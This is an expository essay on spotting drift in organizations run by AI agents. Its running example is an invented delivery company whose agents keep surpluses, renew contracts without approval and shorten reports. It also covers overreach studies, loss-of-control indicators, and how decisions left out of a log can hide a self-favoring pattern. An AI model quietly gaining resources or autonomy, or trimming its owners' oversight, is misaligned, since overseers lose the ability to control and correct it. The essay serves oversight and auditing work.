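# Self-favoring patterns in unaddressed decisions as evidence of organizational drift

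## Why a series of defensible decisions can be suspicious

An organization that acts for other people must make many decisions for which they gave no instructions. Each decision may be easy to defend, but if an unusually large share of them favor the organization, the series may be evidence that it is drifting away from the people it works for. Scholars of government have worried about this in public agencies since at least the 1980s. The same worry now applies to organizations managed by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions.

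### Principals, agents and incomplete instructions

The principal of an organization or agent is the person or body it acts for. When AI agents run an organization, the principals are its human owners or overseers. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989), a law review article on how Congress controls federal agencies, gives the standard account of the difficulty. The principal arranges for the agent to do something that benefits the principal but burdens the agent, and has no perfect and free way of holding the agent to its promise. The usual remedy is to tie the agent's pay to results and to spend money on monitoring.

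Pay doesn't carry over well to an AI agent, which draws no salary. Duet makes a similar but broader point in the World Economic Forum article *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*. A human employee brings judgment, caution and something to lose, but an AI agent has none of these by default, so the organization has to supply the limits from outside.

According to McCubbins and colleagues, better instructions are the best solution where the principals can state the outcome they want, because a legislature can then write into the law what the agency must achieve and how. It cannot do so when the right outcome depends on specialist knowledge, or when knowledge of the problem keeps changing. Company owners are in much the same position. They hire managers partly because the managers will learn things the owners do not know, such as what fuel will cost next March,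 and nobody can write a rule today for every fact that will turn up by then. Adding words does not remove ambiguity either, since a definition that rules out one reading of a phrase contains other phrases that people can read in more than one way. Owners who did foresee and settle every case would have done most of the managers' work themselves.

The remaining decisions are gap decisions, which concern matters that the principals' instructions neither settle nor knowingly leave to the agent. If the owners write "use whichever tire supplier you like", the choice of supplier is not a gap decision, and they have little ground for complaint if the agent always picks the supplier most convenient for itself. In a gap decision, the owners have not given the agent that freedom. They did not think of the question, or thought of it and left it out.

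### Businesses that AI agents already run

Organizations run by AI agents exist on a small scale. The San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of a shop in its home city and a café in Stockholm. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease on the shop and gave an agent named Luna a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna's only instruction was to start a shop there and run it profitably. It chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee (*Meet Mona*, Daily Sabah, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that each business has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

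Neither business has made money. Luna's shop was down $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue.

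Luna's choices show how much a one-line instruction leaves open, and that an agent given one need not favor the organization. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and that it met 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". These answers cost the business money. It is arguable how many of them were gap decisions, because Andon Labs deliberately put Luna in charge of running the shop. Andon Labs also supervises Luna. Stan writes that when one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Andon Labs told Luna to look up the attendance policy that it had written months before, and that humans then reviewed and carried out the dismissal Luna recommended. The reports describe single episodes and give no count of decisions, so they cannot show whether the decisions at either business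 lean one way.

### An invented delivery company

Imagine a simpler case, a company that delivers parcels in one city. Its human owners have handed daily management to a group of AI agents, which plan the routes, hire the drivers, pay the bills and deal with suppliers. In two pages of instructions, the owners set targets for punctual delivery and a yearly budget, require the agents to get their approval for any new contract above a certain sum, and ask for a quarterly report.

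At the end of one quarter the company has money left over, and the instructions do not mention surpluses. The agents keep the money in the company's account as a reserve, noting that vans break down and that winter is expensive.

Some weeks later, the contract for the route-planning software is about to expire. The owners asked to approve new contracts, but nobody wrote anything about renewals. The agents renew on the same terms without asking. They explain in a note that the vans cannot run without the software and that the price has not changed.

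Then the quarterly report falls due, and the agents send a two-page summary with the main figures and a paragraph on each. They could have sent the full accounts with a list of contracts and complaints, but they reason that the owners are busy and that most people would expect a summary.

Suppose the owners ask an outside reviewer to look at any one of these decisions. The reviewer has no instruction to check it against, so can only ask whether a reasonable and faithful agent could have made it. The defensible range is the set of decisions that pass this test. Holding a reserve is prudent in a business with uneven costs. Renewing a working contract at the old price is routine, and waiting for the owners to reply would have left the vans idle. A summary is a normal meaning of "report". The reviewer rightly approves all three.

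But the same reviewer would also have passed the opposite answers. A faithful agent could have paid the surplus out to the owners, or asked them what to do with it. It could have sent a short message about the renewal a month ahead, and it could have attached the accounts to the report. In each case the agents had at least two defensible answers and chose the one that favored the organization. The reserve gives the organization more resources, the renewal gives it more autonomy, and the short report leaves it under less oversight. A self-favoring resolution is an answer that does any of these things compared with another defensible answer. The term describes who gains, not what the agents want or whether they want anything. The reserve still legally belongs to the owners, but they no longer decide how to spend it.

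Gains of this sort can also compound. Money left in the account is available for the next purchase, an unquestioned renewal becomes a precedent for the next one, and owners who see only a summary are less likely to notice either and write a rule about it. The result can be drift, a growing gap between an organization's conduct and what its principals direct or would direct.

Existing lists of warning signs would not catch this. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven indicators that humans may be losing control of an AI system, including the acquisition of resources beyond authorized boundaries. They expect such losses to be gradual in most cases. But the delivery company's agents have crossed no boundary, because none had been set for the decisions in question.

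### The core argument

The case for looking at the whole series has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Review of a single decision tests only whether the answer lies in the defensible range.
2. A faithful agent's answers do not fall on its own side more often than the merits of the decisions warrant.
3. Therefore a persistent excess of self-favoring resolutions carries information that review of single decisions cannot supply.

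A gap decision is one that no instruction covers, so a reviewer can only judge whether it was reasonable. An agent that always chooses the defensible option that most favors itself passes every review, just as a faithful agent does.

The second premise rules out counting the organization's gain as a reason by itself, so the gain should make no difference once the merits are accounted for. A faithful agent need not favor itself half the time, because the merits sometimes favor the organization. A delivery company with old vans, for example, probably should hold a reserve, and an agent deciding purely on the owners' behalf would hold one. The baseline is the share of self-favoring resolutions to expect from a faithful agent on the same decisions, and the lean is the amount by which the observed share exceeds it.

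Some made-up numbers show how the information accumulates. Say that a faithful agent would give a self-favoring answer to half of a certain set of decisions, and that a second agent, which tilts toward itself, would do so for 70% of them. One self-favoring answer is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely to come from the second agent as from the first. This is hardly evidence at all. Now take forty decisions, of which 28 went the organization's way. The ratio becomes

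(0.7/0.5)^28 × (0.3/0.5)^12 ≈ 27,

so the series is about 27 times as likely to come from the tilting agent, even though a reviewer could defend every entry in it. Strictly speaking, then, a single case does carry a little information, but far too little to act on. The calculation also assumes that the agent took each decision afresh. If it settled on a policy once and applied it forty times, there is one observation here and not forty.

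Courts have reasoned in a similar way about evidence. McCubbins and colleagues cite a 1944 federal appeals court case about the National Labor Relations Board's treatment of witnesses. Although an agency may normally believe one witness over another, the court wrote that its findings would be arbitrary if it ignored all the evidence from one side and "with studied design" believed the other. The court was discussing testimony within one dispute, and total disregard is a much stronger pattern than a lean of twenty percentage points. Auditing offers a closer parallel, a rule for accounting estimates that are each reasonable but all err in the same direction.

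There are three main objections. Nobody knows the baseline, because nobody can watch a faithful agent make the same decisions. No two cases are quite alike, so a count may combine decisions that aren't comparable. And competence looks the same as self-interest, since a well-run delivery company would also build a reserve, keep its software running and spare its owners paperwork. These objections don't challenge the first premise. They challenge whether anyone can apply the second, and a reviewer who can't answer them can report only a list of decisions and a suspicion.

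### Bureaucratic drift

Political scientists raised an earlier version of this worry in the theory of bureaucratic drift, which McCubbins and colleagues set out in 1987 and developed in a 1989 article. The theory concerns government agencies that move policy away from what lawmakers intended. The principal is the coalition that passed the law, and the agent is the agency that carries it out.

Their model has three actors: the House, the Senate and the President. The policy each one most prefers can be drawn as a point on a plane. The two axes might be how strict pollution rules are and how far they favor established factories over new ones. The three points form a triangle, and the law the actors agree on is a compromise somewhere inside it. The agency then carries out a slightly different policy. If that policy also lies inside the triangle, at least one of the three prefers it to the original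 bargain. Since a new law needs the consent of all three, an actor who has gained blocks any correction, and the agency keeps its policy. If the agency's policy falls outside the triangle, all three can agree to act, but the new bargain is unlikely to match the old one because the starting point for negotiation has moved.

An agency can therefore depart from its instructions within a certain region without being corrected, even when everyone can see what it did. (This result applies to a game that the parties play once; repeated dealings are more complicated.) The defensible range plays a similar part for the delivery company, but for a different reason. The agency is safe because its principals disagree with one another, whereas the delivery company's agents would be safe even with a single owner, because no individual decision gives that owner grounds for complaint. The model also doesn't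 require the agency to favor itself. It allows drift in any direction, and the paper treats unpredictable drift as a harm in its own right. The theory explains how an uncorrectable region can arise, but the claim that an agent would use that region for its own benefit needs separate evidence.

From this, McCubbins and colleagues conclude that rewards, punishments and oversight after the fact are weaker tools than constraints that apply before the agency acts. Procedures can force an agency to announce a change early, hear objections and give reasons, which leaves the principals time to step in before the new policy has supporters. Their evidence is the history of American air pollution law, which they offer as an illustration, not a full survey. In the main episode, the courts changed the policy by requiring the prevention of significant deterioration in air quality, and they argue that Congress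 could not afterwards recover the bargain it had struck in 1970. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it changed the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures, requiring the agency to keep a more elaborate written record and to state its intentions and the basis for its decisions more clearly.

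## Building the record of decisions

A reviewer needs a written record of a series of decisions before concluding that they lean in one direction. The owners of the hypothetical delivery company never asked their agents to keep one, so the reviewer has to build it from whatever the agents left behind.

### Fixing the scope before looking

If the owners of the delivery company called the reviewer in because the agents had bought two vans nobody expected, a reviewer who searches for similar episodes will end up with a list full of self-favoring resolutions, however the agents behaved the rest of the time. It is safer to write down the period and the kinds of decision to include before opening any files. Here, the reviewer picks the last full financial year and looks for decisions about money and equipment, about who gets to decide, and about what the owners get to see. The van purchase stays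 off the list because it came to the reviewer's attention by favoring the organization. The end date also has to stay fixed, since a reviewer who can keep adding months will probably find a period in which the share of self-favoring resolutions looks striking.

The record must include decisions to do nothing. If a customer wants a complaint to reach the owners and the agents answer it themselves without passing it on, the agents have decided what the owners see, even if nobody noted a decision. The record must also include decisions to ask the owners. Asking usually gives up autonomy, so leaving these decisions out would remove much of the evidence against a self-favoring pattern.

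The reviewer should also keep cases that the owners approved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. One group set standing rules in advance, such as "ask" or "never" for spending money. In that group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them when prompted. Approval is therefore weak evidence that the principal wanted the action. The record should include the question the agents asked the owners, the options they offered, and the owners' reply.

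### Why the organization's own list is not enough

Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American public companies, an auditor cannot find sales missing from a company's books by sampling the recorded sales. The auditor has to sample from a source that would contain the missing sales, such as shipping documents. For the delivery company, the equivalent sources are bank statements, incoming mail, contract expiry dates and the raw logs of what each agent did. Every expired contract and every unspent budget line marks a point where the agents had to make a decision.

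An incomplete list can hide a self-favoring pattern. Suppose the agents made 200 gap decisions in the year, and 130 favored the organization. If the agents filed 60 of those 130 as routine operations and left them out of the decision log, the log would have 140 entries, of which 70, or half, favored the organization, compared with 65 percent of all the decisions. A reviewer who checked all 140 entries would find no errors.

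Even if no one tries to deceive, a log compiled from messages will overstate how often the agents ask the owners about contracts, because renewing a contract without asking produces only a payment.

Raw logs may contain far more entries than anyone can read. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot accept the risk of missing something, and to sample the rest so that every item has a chance of selection. A reviewer could read every decision above a certain sum and a random tenth of the others. The reviewer then has to count each sampled decision ten times when combining the two groups, or the large decisions will be overrepresented.

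When a log is incomplete, the auditor first works out whether the conclusion would change if all the missing items had turned out badly. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider why the documents are missing and whether the reason casts doubt on management's integrity. With AI agents, this includes checking who can edit or delete the logs, because a log that the agents can rewrite is no more reliable than their own summary.

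### Telling gap decisions from the rest

Only some of the decisions on the list are gap decisions. One way to identify them is to give the instructions to several interpreters who work separately, describe the situation without revealing what the agents did, and ask each interpreter what the instructions require. If their answers differ, the instructions probably didn't settle the question.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of this sort made up of five open-source language models. The panel applied 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude. (A constitution here is a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model.) Each judge model read an exchange between a real user and a chatbot and answered yes or no on whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given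 rule. From a random sample of 5,000 exchanges, the panel judged 1,000 against all 56 rules and the full sample against the five most disputed rules.

Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy,

D = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the panel giving each answer. A unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the exchanges. The most disputed rule, which requires a reply to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, split the panel in 94% of them. Even the least disputed, on freedom of thought and religion, did so in 21%. One dissenter is a low bar, though, because a single erratic model can clear it. A reviewer would do better to require two dissenters out of five and to read their reasons.

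*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that disagreement among interpreters reflects defects in their instructions, though the interpreters' own quirks might matter more. The researchers gave twelve models scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. They then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. All five failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of the scenarios on which those five had strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues argue that when every model fails, the specification is often contradictory or ambiguous. They also found scenarios where the models responded in very different ways and all of them passed, as we would expect when the range of defensible responses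 is wide.

Agreement is harder to interpret. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on software tasks, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness because the models share training data and defaults. The most relevant default here is reading rules broadly. All five of He and colleagues' judges tended to do this, and their unprompted answers were often furthest from the "omitted case" reading, a principle of legal interpretation that leaves a matter uncovered if the text does not address it. A panel of models might therefore agree unanimously that "new contract" includes renewals, and the reviewer would record a clear breach of instructions where the instructions don't cover the case. To guard against this, the reviewer can use people as well as models and ask every interpreter to point to the words that settle the matter.

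Telling judges how to read a rule helps them apply it consistently, but a reviewer looking for gaps should leave such instructions out, since they can hide a gap by producing agreement. He et al. tested twelve reading strategies taken from legal practice. For a rule about preferring human control, average entropy, which measures the judges' disagreement, fell from 0.64 to 0.43 when the judges treated anything a rule leaves out as deliberately excluded, but was 0.67 under the omitted-case reading. Judges can also agree on a reading the author never meant. An automated search for less disputed wordings rewrote a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity so that it required an original, safety-promoting song or rhyme.

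For the delivery company, the reviewer uses three people and two models from different developers. Two of the five think the software renewal is a new contract and needs approval, and three think it is not, so the renewal is a gap decision. On the choice of tires, all five point to the sentence that lets the agents use any supplier they like, so the reviewer removes that decision from the list. A decision is also a gap decision if all five agree that the instructions neither cover it nor leave it to the agents.

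### Coding which way each decision went

The interpreters' conflicting answers provisionally define the defensible range. People other than the interpreters should then judge which answers favor the organization. Each coder gets the situation and the defensible answers in random order, without seeing the agents' notes or knowing which answer they chose, and marks which answer would leave the organization with more resources, more autonomy or less oversight. Someone else then matches the marks to what the agents did. A coder who has read a fluent explanation of a choice may well find it neutral, and one who knows why the owners hired the reviewer may see self-interest everywhere.

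Some cases have more than two possible answers. For example, the agents could keep a surplus, pay it out, or keep half. Keeping half counts as a self-favoring resolution because it leaves the organization with more than a full payout would. The baseline for this case therefore has to be two-thirds, the rate at which an agent choosing at random among the three would favor the organization.

Coders also need an "unclear" category for decisions that they can't confidently classify as self-favoring or not. For example, sending the owners 400 pages of accounts instead of a two-page summary gives them more information but may leave them knowing less. Forcing coders to classify such cases adds noise to the count, and quietly deleting them lets the reviewer influence it, so they belong on a separate list.

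At least two coders should mark every case, so that the reviewer can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people choosing between two labels at random will agree about half the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues used three models to judge compliance and allowed "ambiguous" as a verdict. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, but kappa was 0.42, which implies they would have agreed roughly 48% of the time by chance. If coders agreed this loosely about the direction of decisions, a reviewer could not be sure whether a ten-point lean came from the agents or from the coding.

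People can agree much more closely when the categories are concrete. In a separate part of the permissions study, Yan had three people independently label 120 tools that AI agents can use, such as one for sending email. They recorded each tool's main action, how sensitive its data are, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. Kappa was 0.89 for both data sensitivity and outside effects, and a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.88 for the main action. A language model matched the human consensus on 96% of the main actions but only about 86% of the other two labels. A model would therefore be useful for sorting a long log by type of action, but people should still judge who gains.

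Yan also refined the instructions for an automated classifier on 20 of the tools, then tested the classifier on the remaining 100 without changing the instructions further. The reviewer should likewise practice on cases that will not enter the record. Yan's annotators saw only each tool's name, description and input format, so their labels describe what a tool appears to do. Labels based on a thin description of a decision have the same limitation.

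In a plain count, a box of printer paper matters as much as a five-year lease. To account for stakes, the reviewer can give each decision a weight w and calculate a weighted share, Σwx / Σw, where x is 1 for a self-favoring resolution and 0 otherwise. Take nine small decisions of weight 1, three of them self-favoring, and one self-favoring lease of weight 10. The plain share is 4 out of 10, or 40%, while the weighted share is 13 out of 19, or 68%. The reviewer should report both, because a single large decision can swing the weighted share. The coders should set the weights before they learn what the agents chose.

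### Hard cases

The economist William Niskanen built a well-known theory of government agencies on the idea that they seek larger budgets. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disagreed in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), arguing that a bigger budget benefits the agency as a whole but does little for the individual officials who would have to fight for it. In his bureau-shaping model, senior officials would rather run a small, elite office with interesting work close to political power, so they hand routine and risky work to contractors or other public bodies.

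If the delivery company's agents hand night deliveries and the complaints line to a contractor, the budget shrinks, which is a loss for the organization on Niskanen's view. But the agents have also shed the work that brings the most questions from the owners, and complaints now go to a firm that does not report to the owners. By the definition, both answers are self-favoring, because keeping the work would have meant more resources and handing it over meant less oversight. The reviewer has to place each case under one heading, the one on which the answers differ most, before anyone knows which answer the agents gave. Dunleavy's theory rests on the preferences of human officials, which AI agents may not share, but the coding doesn't depend on preferences.

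Other gains are part of the job. If the owners want punctual deliveries in a growing city, the company will need more drivers, and hiring them increases its resources. A test from contract law helps to separate such gains from more worrying ones. Burton's *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform* (1980) examines contracts that leave one party some discretion. As Feinman's *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* explains the argument, a party that makes a contract chooses some opportunities and gives up others, and its partner forms expectations on that basis. The party acts in bad faith if it uses its discretion to take back what it gave up.

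An AI agent gave up nothing when it took the job, so the reviewer has to test each decision against what the owners kept for themselves. They kept the profits and the approval of large new contracts. Renewing a large contract without asking takes some of that control from the owners, but hiring drivers to meet their target takes nothing they kept. The reviewer can note the result in a separate column, next to the direction.

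Courts do not often reason this way. In *Waiving Good Faith*, Fagan (2020) analyzed the text of more than 20,000 good-faith cases by computer and found little use of Burton's test, although judges may apply it without naming it. Courts mostly ask whether conduct violates community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness. That wider standard can also cover a party that has met all its express obligations, as the landlord had in a New Jersey case Feinman describes. The tenant lost an option because the landlord and its lawyer kept evading the matter until it was too late, and the court found a breach of good faith in the landlord's whole course of conduct.

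### The delivery company's count

The invented company is small enough for the reviewer to read everything. Each entry records the facts as they stood on the day of the decision, so that someone with no stake can later decide the case afresh. A tag links decisions that stem from the same policy, because they are not independent. The finished record contains 200 gap decisions with a clear direction, of which 130 (65%) are self-favoring.

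| Kind of decision | Gap decisions | Self-favoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Autonomy | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Oversight | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The coders marked another 24 decisions unclear. The overall share would be 58% if all of them had gone against the organization and 69% if all had favored it. None of these percentages is evidence of bias yet, since a faithful agent in a company with old vans might also have kept more than half of the disputed money.

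When the decisions are sorted by date, 58 of the first 100 favored the organization, compared with 72 of the second 100. The rise could be drift, or it could come from a change in the kinds of decision. If all the autonomy and oversight decisions had come first and all the resource decisions second, the counts would be 58 and 72 with no change in the agents' behavior. The reviewer checks the dates and finds 50 resource, 30 autonomy and 20 oversight decisions in each half, so the mix does not explain the rise.

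## Choosing the baseline

In the invented delivery company's record, 130 of 200 gap decisions (65%) favored the organization. Whether that share is too high depends on the baseline, the share of the same decisions that a faithful agent would have made in the organization's favor. Researchers who study cheating sometimes know their baseline exactly, so a baseline is easiest to understand in their experiments.

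### Dice and coins

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result on a computer. Students who reported a 1 to 5 received that many Swiss francs, and those who reported a 6 received nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair. Only the first roll counted, so the number left showing at the end didn't reveal the first roll, and nobody could show that a particular student had lied.

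A fair die produces each payoff 16.7% of the time. Among the 389 students taking part for the first time, 35.0% claimed five francs, 27.2% claimed four and only 6.4% reported the roll that paid nothing. About 62% therefore claimed one of the two highest payoffs, compared with the 33% expected from honest reports. The average claim was about 3.5 francs, while honest reports would average 2.5.

The researchers could also estimate how many students were honest. If nobody lies in order to earn nothing, the 6.4% who reported zero were all honest. Honest students should roll the zero one time in six, so they make up at most 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%, of the group. The researchers could also estimate how many students would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Only 16.7% of students should have rolled a five, and the share who reported one was 18.3 points higher. Multiplying that excess by 6/5,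 to include would-be liars who happened to roll a five, gives at most 22%.

Some of the others seem to have lied only partially, claiming four francs instead of five. The researchers suggest that such people want to disguise the lie, perhaps even from themselves. An organization's occasional decisions against itself are therefore not strong evidence of impartiality, since an agent can favor itself without taking everything on offer. The excess also grew with practice. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%.

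*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) used a simpler choice. Each participant, a female undergraduate, decided whether she or another participant would get the more attractive of two tasks. The other task was dull. When the researchers did not mention morality, 16 of 20 took the better task themselves. In another of the paper's studies, participants could flip a coin to decide. Ten of the 20 did, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine of ten flippers the better task only about 1% of the time. Some participants might have been vague about which side meant what, but a follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy*, reports that the result was still unfair when the coin was clearly labeled.

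### Why gap decisions are different

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also ran a version with no die. They told 34 students that payments would vary and let each pick any amount from zero to five francs. Of the students, 85% took the full five. In the main experiment, the same figure would have been overwhelming evidence of lying, but here it was not evidence of wrongdoing because no rule required anyone to take less.

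A gap decision lies somewhere between the two versions. The agent is supposed to decide on the merits, so it is not free to take whatever it likes. But nobody knows beforehand how often the merits favor the organization. If pᵢ is the chance that a faithful agent would give a self-favoring answer to decision i, the baseline for n decisions is the average

b = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For the claim of four or five francs, every pᵢ is one third, but for gap decisions pᵢ varies by case. A faithful agent will nearly always renew software that the vans cannot run without, but it will rarely have good reason to keep a serious complaint from the owners. If a record contains 120 decisions with a p of 0.8 and 80 with a p of 0.3, the baseline is (96 + 24) / 200, or 60%.

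A baseline of even odds assumes that the average is one half, which usually has no basis even though it looks neutral. The owners set up the delivery company to deliver parcels. Because it needs money, staff and some freedom of action to do that, decisions made on the merits will often favor it. Owners also tend to write rules about the matters on which they expect trouble, such as large new contracts, so the matters they leave out may mostly be ones where their interests match the organization's. Cases with more than two possible answers can raise the average further.

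A baseline of even odds can also hide self-favoring. Suppose the owners have provided a generous budget and good equipment, so that a faithful agent would decide for the organization only 40% of the time. An organization that decides for itself 50% of the time would look balanced against even odds, but it favors itself ten percentage points more often than a faithful agent would.

### How auditors get around the problem

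Auditors face a similar difficulty with accounting estimates, the figures that managers have to judge because they cannot look them up. For example, a company has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay. The evidence usually supports a range of amounts.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results, an estimate outside the reasonable range counts as a misstatement. An estimate inside the range ordinarily does not, even if the evidence better supports another amount. To catch bias within the reasonable range, paragraph .27 has the auditor compare each recorded estimate with the one best supported by the evidence. If every estimate was reasonable but the differences all raise earnings, or all lower them, the auditor has to evaluate whether management may be biased.

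Say that the delivery company's accounts include three estimated costs, in thousands of dollars:

| Cost | Reasonable range | Best supported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills customers won't pay | 80–120 | 100 | 85 |
| Claims for damaged parcels | 40–60 | 50 | 42 |
| Wear on the vans | 190–230 | 210 | 195 |

Each recorded figure is within its range, so there is no misstatement to correct. But all three are below the best-supported figure, and together they make the year's profit $38,000 higher than the evidence suggests. Three estimates are too few to prove much, though the PCAOB treats such a pattern as a reason to look further. If the auditor identifies bias, they then work out whether its effect, added to any uncorrected errors, makes the accounts materially wrong.

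International Standard on Auditing 540 contains a parallel duty. The Australian text that conforms with it, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2022), requires auditors to consider whether management's judgments, "even if they are individually reasonable, are indicators of possible management bias". It defines bias as a lack of neutrality, which can be unintentional, and calls it fraudulent only if managers intend to mislead. An auditor can therefore raise possible bias without having to explain what the managers wanted, which is useful when the managers are AI agents. The IAASB, which issues the international standard, has since extended this duty. According to its *Professional Skepticism in Going Concern & Fraud* (2025), auditors must also ask whether managers' judgments about their company's ability to stay in business, though individually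 reasonable, together suggest bias.

In this method, the auditor works out the best-supported answer to each question and then checks in which direction the company's estimates differ from it, so no one has to say what share of estimates ought to raise profits. A reviewer of gap decisions can likewise work out, for each decision, which answer would have served the owners best on the facts available. The baseline is the share of those answers that favor the organization.

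The analogy with accounting estimates is weaker in two places. An auditor can measure how far an estimate is from the best-supported figure, because both are amounts of money, but can't measure a choice between a summary and full accounts this way. The auditor can also check many estimates later against what customers paid, but nobody will find out whether the owners would have been better off with a longer quarterly report.

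### Re-decision by people with no stake

The closest equivalent to the auditor's best-supported estimate is a re-decision, in which someone with no stake in the case decides it again without knowing the original answer. At the delivery company, the reviewer could recruit three people who have managed small transport businesses. Each gets the owners' instructions, the facts as they stood on the day and the defensible answers in random order, and picks the answer that best serves the owners. They don't see the agents' justifications. The coders have already marked which answers favor the organization, so the re-deciders don't need to judge that. For each case, the share of the three who pick a self-favoring answer is a rough estimate of pᵢ.

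Keeping the agents' answer from the re-decider is stricter than what auditors do. Under the Australian standard, an auditor who develops a separate estimate does so to evaluate management's figure, and may use management's own methods, assumptions or data. A re-decider who saw the agents' answer would probably be drawn toward it, especially if it was reasonable, as nearly all of these answers are.

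Re-decision still depends on the facts in the file, and much of the file comes from the agents. If they recorded three quotes for a new van and never looked into repairing the old one, the re-deciders will see a choice among new vans. The baseline will then be too high and hide part of the lean. Filling in the facts from outside sources helps, but sources such as bank statements don't show options the agents never looked into.

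The re-deciders may also be worse at the job. Someone who has not spent a year watching the vans break down may wrongly think the reserve is too large. The baseline is then too low, and good management looks like self-interest. Using people with experience of the trade reduces this problem, but they may share managers' preference for large reserves. Language models are cheaper and could re-decide every case many times. But they have measurable tendencies when instructions don't cover a case, and a model related to the one that runs the company might have the same bias, which would make the baseline look neutral when it is not.

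A subtler problem with judging each case on the facts at the time is that earlier decisions shaped those facts. Once the agents have kept the surplus, the company has a reserve, and spending some of it on two vans may be sensible. A re-decider who approves the vans is accepting the result of the earlier choice. If an organization's gains compound, case-by-case re-decision will identify only the first step as possibly self-favoring, and the later ones will look sensible. The reviewer can use the tags that link related decisions to find such chains, then ask the re-deciders to work through a few of them from the start, basing each decision on their own earlier answers.

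Reviewers' time limits how many cases they can re-decide. Three people spending twenty minutes on each of 200 cases would need 200 hours in total. A reviewer with less time can re-decide a random sample, but the baseline will be less certain.

### Asking the owners afterward

The owners are the best authority on what they want, but their answers are a poor baseline for what a faithful agent should have done in October, because they now know how things turned out. If the winter was mild, they will say that the company never needed such a large reserve, and if half the fleet broke down in January, they will be glad of it.

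Owners can also have wishes that nobody could have guessed. One might have enjoyed reading all 400 pages of the accounts, for example. An agent that sent the usual summary was still faithful, but it would be counted as departing from what the owner wanted. A baseline built on such answers mixes the agents' lean with the owners' failure to say what they had in mind.

How the reviewer puts the question to owners also matters. Owners who hear about a decision through the agents' explanation may approve it too readily, as Yan's participants did with overreach, while owners who hired an investigator because they were suspicious may reject it too readily. It seems better to use owners as a check. The reviewer can give them the same blind files as the re-deciders for a few dozen cases and look for kinds of decision on which the two groups consistently differ.

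### Comparable organizations and the *Hazelwood* case

A reviewer could also use the conduct of similar organizations as the baseline, counting how often the managers of other delivery companies kept a surplus or renewed a contract without asking. American courts have long made such comparisons in employment cases, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows how much the choice of comparison group can affect the result.

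The federal government accused Hazelwood, a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis, of a pattern or practice of discrimination against Black teachers. Principals had almost unlimited discretion in hiring. Their only general guidance was to choose the "most competent" person available, so it would have been hard to say that any particular choice was wrong. In the two school years after the relevant law began to apply to public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

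The government compared this with all teachers in St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of whom were Black. The district answered that the city had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, which distorted the comparison. In the county without the city, the figure was 5.7%. With n hires and a baseline of b, the expected number of Black teachers is nb. Chance variation around this number has a standard deviation, or typical size, of

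√(n × b × (1 − b)).

With a baseline of 15.4%, the expected number of hires is about 62 and the standard deviation is about 7.3, so the actual number, 15, is more than six standard deviations below expectation. With a baseline of 5.7%, the expected number is about 23 and the standard deviation is about 4.7, so 15 is less than two standard deviations below. The Court took a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign that hiring was not random with respect to race. The choice of baseline therefore determined whether the 15 hires were strong or fairly weak statistical evidence of discrimination.

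The trial court had used a third comparison, between the proportion of Black teachers in the district and the proportion of Black pupils, which was just over 2%. It had found the statistics unpersuasive. By that measure, 15 Black teachers among 405 hires would have been more than expected. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison outright because a school district hires from the pool of qualified teachers.

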